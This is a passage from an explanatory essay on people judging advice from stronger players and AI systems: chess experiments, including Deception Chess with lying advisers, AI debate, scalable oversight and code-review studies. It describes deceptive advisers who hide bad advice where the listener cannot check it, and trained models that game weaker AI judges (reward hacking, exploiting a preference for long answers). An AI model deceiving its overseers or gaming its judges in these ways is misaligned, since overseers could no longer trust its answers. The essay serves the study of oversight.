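In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired each participant with Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to a rating of 1500. The participants knew that their partner was a program but not how strong it was. After some practice positions, each played one full game against a computer opponent close to their own rating. Before every move, they chose whether to be the hand or the brain.

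Before playing, 14 of the 21 participants said they would rather be the hand if their partner was much stronger, and 13 said they would rather be the brain if their partner was weaker or about equal. In the games, they were the hand for 609 moves and the brain for 558. They switched roles on 405 of the 1,167 moves, about 35%. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4.

Players made worse moves after switching roles, losing an average of 79 centipawns by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 60 when they kept the same role. These averages exclude positions that were already decided. After allowing for differences between players, Nargund and colleagues estimated that the loss was 29% larger after a switch (p = 0.005). Switching may not have caused the worse moves, because players may have switched when they were confused or had run out of ideas, and would then have played badly in either role.

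Yang had reported that players switched more often in complex positions, but the larger study did not confirm this. It measured a position's "fragility", roughly how close it is to a turning point, and found no significant difference in fragility between positions before players switched and positions before they stayed (p = 0.13). The estimated difference was in the direction Yang described, so the study doesn't rule out the effect. Fragility may also differ from how difficult a position feels to a particular player.

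In interviews, players gave two main reasons for choosing a role. They often became the hand when they had too many options or too little time, because Maia's choice of piece narrowed the search. They became the brain when they wanted to limit the damage Maia could do. One player took that role for the rest of the game after an early move lost a knight. Another let Maia choose the piece to move when one was under attack, to test whether it would respond to the threat.

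Players rated their trust in Maia at 3, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 6, though Nargund and colleagues called this a lack of trust. Winners gave an average of 3.4 and the others 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

A few players began to suspect Maia of sabotage. One became convinced that it was deliberately playing worse as the game went on, and another thought it could find good moves but sometimes chose not to. Maia was only imitating the mistakes of a club player, but its mixture of good and bad moves looked intentional.

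The study shows how people divide work with a program, but not how well they rely on it in terms of the four outcomes above, because the person and Maia each chose part of every move and nobody recorded what either would have played alone. Each player also had only one game to learn about their partner.

### When the adviser may want the player to lose

Maia's players were wrong to suspect sabotage, but an adviser could be designed to mislead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment in which a player would receive advice from a program much stronger than either the player or the opponent. The program would be designed to make the player either win or lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. The researchers would make a hostile adviser likely enough that ignoring the advice was better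 than always following it.

The proposal used chess as a small model of a future in which people consult an AI system they can't fully trust. If a player could learn to benefit from such advice, people might have some hope of doing the same with a more general system. The plan was to start with programs as both the advisers and the player, train them together, and bring in people afterwards.

A player can be right to follow an adviser who is probably lying. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of several doors, where only the adviser knows which. If there are three doors and a 40% chance that the adviser is honest, following the advice wins 40% of the time. Choosing one of the other two doors wins only 30% of the time, because the player still has to guess between them. Similarly, a chess player in a nearly lost position has little to lose by following the advice.

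Miller and colleagues expected a hostile adviser to give mostly sensible advice in an ordinary position, since suggesting obviously bad moves would reveal its purpose. But too much good advice could leave the player with a position that is easy to win without help.

An honest adviser can also have trouble being believed, because the best move can look strange to a person and a liar can make any argument that an honest adviser can. To be believed, the honest adviser may have to recommend moves that both are good and look good.

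### Two games of Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested testing whether people could play chess better with advice from three experts if two of the experts were lying. In 2023 a member of the online forum LessWrong, posting as Zane, organised a version with human advisers, which became known as Deception Chess.

A listener played against a computer opponent while three stronger players gave advice in a shared online chat. One adviser, chosen at random, was honest, and the other two wanted the listener to lose. The listener did not know which was which. The advisers could give reasons and argue with one another. Zane did not want them to use engines, because then they could not have explained their recommendations.

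The ideal opponent would be strong enough to beat the listener but weak enough to lose to the advisers. *Deception Chess*, Zane's report on the first game, describes how hard it was to find such an opponent. The second game had a bigger skill gap between the listener and the advisers.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | Very roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
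| Computer opponent | Estimated at 1200–1300 | Officially 1400, probably weaker |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Listener won | Listener lost |

The first listener, Alex, tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He treated agreement between all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that seemed risky. He could tell he was playing better than usual, because the advisers suggested moves he recognised as good but would not have considered himself. Althöfer had relied on the same difference between recognising a good move and finding one.

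But Alex was wrong about the advisers. After the game he thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to gain Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer opponent played so badly that he had no good opportunity. Miller and colleagues had described this risk three years earlier.

Aphyer, a deceptive adviser, even rescued Alex by accident. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played something safer. When they checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped.

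The second listener, Max, judged the advisers better but lost. After the game he was sure that one adviser had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he identified the other with 90% confidence. At the decisive moment, however, he had followed the adviser he later named as a liar, although the honest one insisted the move was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and may not yet have been so sure whom to trust.

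Max was also confused about chess notation, and at least one of his moves was not the one his advisers meant. Zane considered this a flaw in the test. A reader replied that confusion is part of being much less expert than one's advisers, and that an honest adviser should be able to prevent it. Both objections matter because if Max would have lost even with three honest advisers, his defeat is not evidence that the deception worked.

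Nobody played a comparison game with only honest advisers or with no advisers. Alex's win is some evidence that the advice helped, because a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores only about 9% on average. But his rating and the computer's were rough guesses, and one win in two games is compatible with any true chance of winning from about 1% to 99%.

Ten games could have been enough to answer a simple version of the question. A listener with a 10% chance of winning each game would win four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. If advice from a mixed group raised the chance of winning each game to 50%, the listener would win four or more 83% of the time. Zane later wrote that he organised only two games.

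Another reader suggested first testing, without any deception, how well players can tell which of two engines is better from their recommendations. If players can't tell a strong adviser from a weak one when both are honest, we would learn little about deception from their failure to spot a dishonest one. A single move is usually not enough to judge by, because weak and strong engines often both suggest reasonable moves. The reader also wondered whether people might side with the weaker engine because its moves look more like their own.

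### Honest error and deliberate error

A lying adviser can be harder to catch than an honest one who is wrong equally often. Suppose each gives bad advice on two of the 40 moves in a game, and the listener can recognise bad advice in 70% of positions. If the honest adviser's mistakes occur at random, the listener catches both in 49% of games. If the liar knows which positions the listener can't judge and gives bad advice only in those, the listener catches neither mistake. Both advisers have been right 95% of the time, so the listener can't tell them apart by their past accuracy.

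The contrast is smaller in practice, because positions that confuse an honest adviser often confuse the listener too. A human liar also has to guess what the listener can see and may misjudge the position, as Aphyer did.

Disagreement helps with both kinds of error. In Max's game, the honest adviser's objection showed him exactly which position to examine, just as a 3-Hirn coordinator knows where to look when two engines propose different moves. But Max had neither the time nor the knowledge to decide who was right. In Alex's game, a bad suggestion at move 17 met little opposition because the honest adviser had overlooked the reply. Following the majority would not have been safe either, because most of the advisers were lying.

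A listener can settle a disagreement between advisers more easily in some positions than in others. If one adviser claims that a move loses the queen by force, the listener can follow the variation and check. If they disagree about which pawn structure will be better 20 moves later, there may be nothing definite to check. *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane's plan for a later experiment, favoured positions in which the best move rests on general strategy, because tactical solutions are often easy to verify. A separate post, *AI debate*, invited club players to judge written arguments between two imaginary AI advisers about a chess position. Listeners could protect themselves from misleading advice by choosing forcing lines, as freestyle teams tended to do.

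Choosing between two moves can be hard even when nobody argues for the wrong one. RealChess' *ChooseMove* puzzles pair the computer's top move with a mistake that somebody played in a real game, and RealChess calls the task very difficult. At least one player found each wrong move convincing enough to play, so a lying adviser would want moves of this kind. An engine that makes an honest mistake doesn't choose the move for its effect on the listener.

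Playing the position forward is a better check, but it is less reliable against a deceptive adviser, who could play well during the test and give bad advice afterwards. The programs in *Playing Chess With the Devil* may "lie" too, but only by making errors in fixed positions, so Alice can expose them with test games. Zane wanted to stop the advisers from playing test games against each other, since he thought people would have no such trial run with a powerful AI system. A participant pointed out that this ban would be hard to enforce, because advisers who discuss one variation after another are already playing part of a game.

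Suspicion can also hurt a player whose adviser is honest. Chris Land, who proposed his own version of the game, remarked that against a reasonably strong opponent almost any human advice looks deceptive, even when it isn't meant to be. At move 30 of the first game, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending that he considered won. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex played another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept such suggestions to himself to protect Alex's trust, but then he would have been helping Alex by being less than completely honest.

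## What does the chess experience say about supervising other machine advice?

By 2015, people were citing centaur chess in arguments about war and work. That November, Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, made "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" the centre of a new military strategy. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, quoted him on Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue and described people as the one American advantage that China could not simply copy or steal. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, called Work's idea "centaur warfighting" and named centaur chess as the model, though accounts often date the phrase to 2016. Work was fairly cautious, and in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) he described the strategy as a hypothesis about where artificial intelligence would lead.

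According to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015), Jason Matheny, who directed a research agency for the US intelligence services, said that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer could beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer. Yet the centaurs' lead over unaided engines in the 2014 Freestyle Battle was small enough to be due to chance. James Bridle made nearly the same claim as Matheny in 2018, a year after an engine finished ahead of every centaur in the Ultimate Challenge.

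Other writers used freestyle chess to predict a lasting role for people. A 2016 article from NDU Press, a US military publisher, cited it as a demonstration that people would still have a role as computers caught up with the brain. In July 2017 Michael Kitces published an article on what "cyborg chess" could teach financial planners. Krakowski and colleagues published their study of centaurs in a management journal, but an employer can't learn from it whether adding a person improves on the machine alone.

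An army or a hospital may keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons, which can't be tested with chess. But if the person is there to improve the decisions, the person and machine together have to be compared with the machine deciding alone.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

Researchers have made that comparison in many other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper gives the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

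On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, an AI system was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. On bird photographs the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

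Althöfer's results seem to contradict this pattern, since in 1992 he improved on two engines that were both about 300 rating points stronger than he was, but his task was different. In most of the pooled experiments, the person formed an opinion and also decided whether to prefer it to the AI's answer. A weaker person can then harm the team in two ways, by proposing worse answers and by choosing badly between the proposals. Althöfer only chose between proposals from two engines of about equal strength, and under the break-even model a weaker chooser can still help in that case.

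The 2024 average also mixed older and newer AI systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Confirmation bias* that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they analysed the studies from 2022 and 2023 separately. That result might have raised hopes that teams were catching up with the better of their members.

A larger review, which shares almost no studies with the earlier one, has since made that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

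Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything. Comparing the team with the higher of two measured scores, the person's or the AI's, is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher score may be partly luck. If people and AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent results, this raises the standard by about 0.08, which is too little to explain a loss of 0.35.

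AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and called this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Their results on what makes teams better are exploratory. Teams that divided a task into parts did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations.

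### Debate between AI systems

Researchers in AI safety face a problem similar to Althöfer's. They want people to supervise AI systems that are better than people at the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting two such systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

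The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues presented this as something to test for each kind of question. Their example from the board game Go shows why it might hold. A novice can't judge a single move by a very strong program, but can count the score if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play to the end. Lipton and Regan's test games use the same idea in chess.

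A debate can also narrow a large claim to one small enough to check. Suppose one debater claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The debater must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the claim about at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. After 20 halvings, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

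Irving and colleagues expressed the general idea in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations, and q a question:

- The judge alone can answer H(q).
- With one adviser, the question becomes ∃x H(q, x): is there evidence x that the judge accepts?
- With an opponent, it becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): is there evidence x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y?

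Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it does not show that real debates work.

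In Irving and colleagues' only experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few visible pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. Irving and colleagues stressed that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge is genuine.

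A 3-Hirn coordinator saw moves and sometimes evaluations and predicted lines, but never arguments. The engines didn't respond to each other's proposals, and they gained nothing when he played their move. Debaters, by contrast, are rewarded for convincing the judge, so training can favour persuasive statements as well as true ones. The coordinator could also tell from the result of the game whether his choices had worked, whereas the judge's verdict may be the only result of a debate about an open question. Deception Chess was closer to debate, because its advisers argued and some of them wanted the listener to lose.

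### What happens when people judge a debate?

Recent experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign and that is false half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, gave each person only one debate to judge, and also tested AI models as judges.

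| Judge | Advice | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

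In both experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate and slightly less accurately after hearing one adviser. Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued for a false answer, only about half of the people who had started with the right answer kept it.

The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests, because the debate group started about 10 points lower than the consultancy group. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the groups' final scores differ by only about 1.2 standard errors.

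An adviser that argues for a false answer half the time is also easy to improve on. A real adviser is usually right more often, so a judge can do well just by agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues tested this case with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. The participants knew it was right most of the time. Some of them read its arguments for both possible answers before questioning it.

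Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. When a model is right three times out of four, losing one percentage point of accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels a three-point gain on the cases it gets wrong. For the same reason, it is hard for a chess player to do better by overruling a strong engine.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with AI help had outperformed both people alone and AI alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. The researchers suggest that part of the team's advantage came from a simple strategy in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't.

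### When can a weaker AI model judge?

The mixed results with AI judges may depend on how well the critic spots mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference with the other two.

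Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the condition makes sense in chess too, since a second engine is of little use if it can't find the first one's mistakes or if the chooser doesn't look at the position where the engines disagree.

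In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during training, where a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. They trained a stronger Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker one as the judge. Without a critic, the model's answers became less accurate even as they increasingly convinced the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The best accuracy was 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

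In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer criticisms and winning almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they could prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the Elo formula in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to estimate how the success of supervision depends on the gap in ability. For debate, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success when the supervised system was 400 points above the first supervisor, even with intermediate models helping to bridge the gap. A chess player 400 points weaker than an opponent would expect to score 9%. The scales differ, but the comparison is consistent with the idea that judging is easier than playing. Supervision that failed almost half the time would still be a poor safeguard, and the estimated chance of success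 falls further for stronger systems.

### The limit set by the reviewer's time

Debates and 3-Hirn games give the judge time for each decision. At a company that uses AI to write software, the number of decisions may grow faster than the number of people who can make them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from January 2024 to April 2026.

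After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target. AI tools were writing about 90% of the changes, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review now covered more than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. A reviewer who used to have 30 minutes for each change would have only 15 after the number doubled, and the added changes were also larger.

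Developers did not have to undo or repair more changes. Perhaps the AI-written code was good enough to need less human review, or automated review caught the mistakes. But these measures miss flaws that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works now may be hard to change next year. The company also placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools, so output may rise less elsewhere.

Evidence from other projects points to the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage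 points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes, so it may reflect differences between developers more than differences in how people treat AI-written code.

Freestyle teams had the same problem on a smaller scale when the organisers shortened the games in 2006.

### Do the conditions from chess hold elsewhere?

Choosing between engines worked under favourable conditions. Games had clear results within hours, ratings measured the engines' strength, and Althöfer could pick two programs that were different but similarly strong. Other fields meet these conditions only in part:

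| Condition | Code | Medicine | Research advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcomes | Tests check what a program does, but not whether it will be easy to maintain | Later tests confirm some diagnoses | An experiment can fail for several reasons |
| Quick feedback | Minutes for tests, months for design flaws | Days to years | Often months or years |
| Measured strength | Possible on problems with reliable tests | Possible on past cases with a known diagnosis | Difficult for open questions |
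| Different advisers | Available, but their mistakes may overlap | Available, but their mistakes may overlap | Available, but their mistakes may overlap |
| Modest gap in strength | Varies by task | Varies by task and by doctor | Mostly unknown |

Reviewing code is most like chess when a test can settle a disagreement. A reviewer can run both versions of a program, much as a player can try out two moves. Choosing a design for a large system is more like judging a pawn structure, because the consequences appear much later.

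In medicine, an average result may be a poor guide for an individual doctor. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which AI assistance helped some readers of medical images and hurt others, in ways that were hard to predict. It also cites 2023 research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to the AI when it was right. A hospital would therefore need to measure the AI alone, each reader alone, and each reader with the AI on the same cases. Feedback from daily work is incomplete because a doctor may never learn of a disease missed in a patient sent home.

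Research advice meets the fewest of the conditions. The exception is predicting the results of finished studies, as people and language models did in neuroscience, because the answers are known. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when to collect independent judgements and when an experiment should settle a disagreement. Settling a disagreement by experiment resembles playing a chess position forward, but an experiment may take months of work, so a researcher can check far fewer disagreements than a chess player can.

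Using different advisers seems to help outside chess as well, at least when AI models act as judges. Carro and colleagues let panels of seven models discuss a debate before deciding. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

A small gap in strength is likely to become the hardest condition to meet. In the simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein, both the expert and the trained chooser failed when the gap was large. As AI systems improve, a person's own answer will become less useful as the second proposal. Having the person choose between two strong systems may then help more, if the systems' mistakes differ enough.

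### Practical rules

The best-supported rule is to measure the AI alone before claiming that a person improves its results. The AI should get the same cases and resources in this test as the person and AI get when working together. An organisation can also record each time someone overrules the AI and check later which answer was better. If the AI is much stronger than the person, the default should be to accept its answer unless the person can verify that it made a specific mistake.

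Disagreement between two independent systems is a good guide to where a reviewer should look first. But two advisers can be wrong together, as Berger and colleagues found, so reviewers should also check a random sample of cases where the systems agree. For code and logic problems, the experiments by Elasky and colleagues support asking a capable critic for one independent criticism and then verifying it, but give no reason to hold a long debate.

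A judge's confidence can help decide which cases need more work. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of all their judgements, and in 75.0% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of the judgements reached that level, and because a quarter of those were wrong, a serious decision would need another check even when the judge was confident.

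When several people judge the same case, collecting their votes seems better than relying on discussion. In the same experiments, votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while discussion after the debate left individual accuracy almost unchanged. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers they had already collected, so nobody has yet tested voting as a separate procedure.

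For code review, He and colleagues provide good evidence that an organisation should plan for reviewers' time before it increases the number of changes. At the company they studied, counting approvals would not have revealed the problem, because reviewers were still approving changes but commenting on fewer of them.
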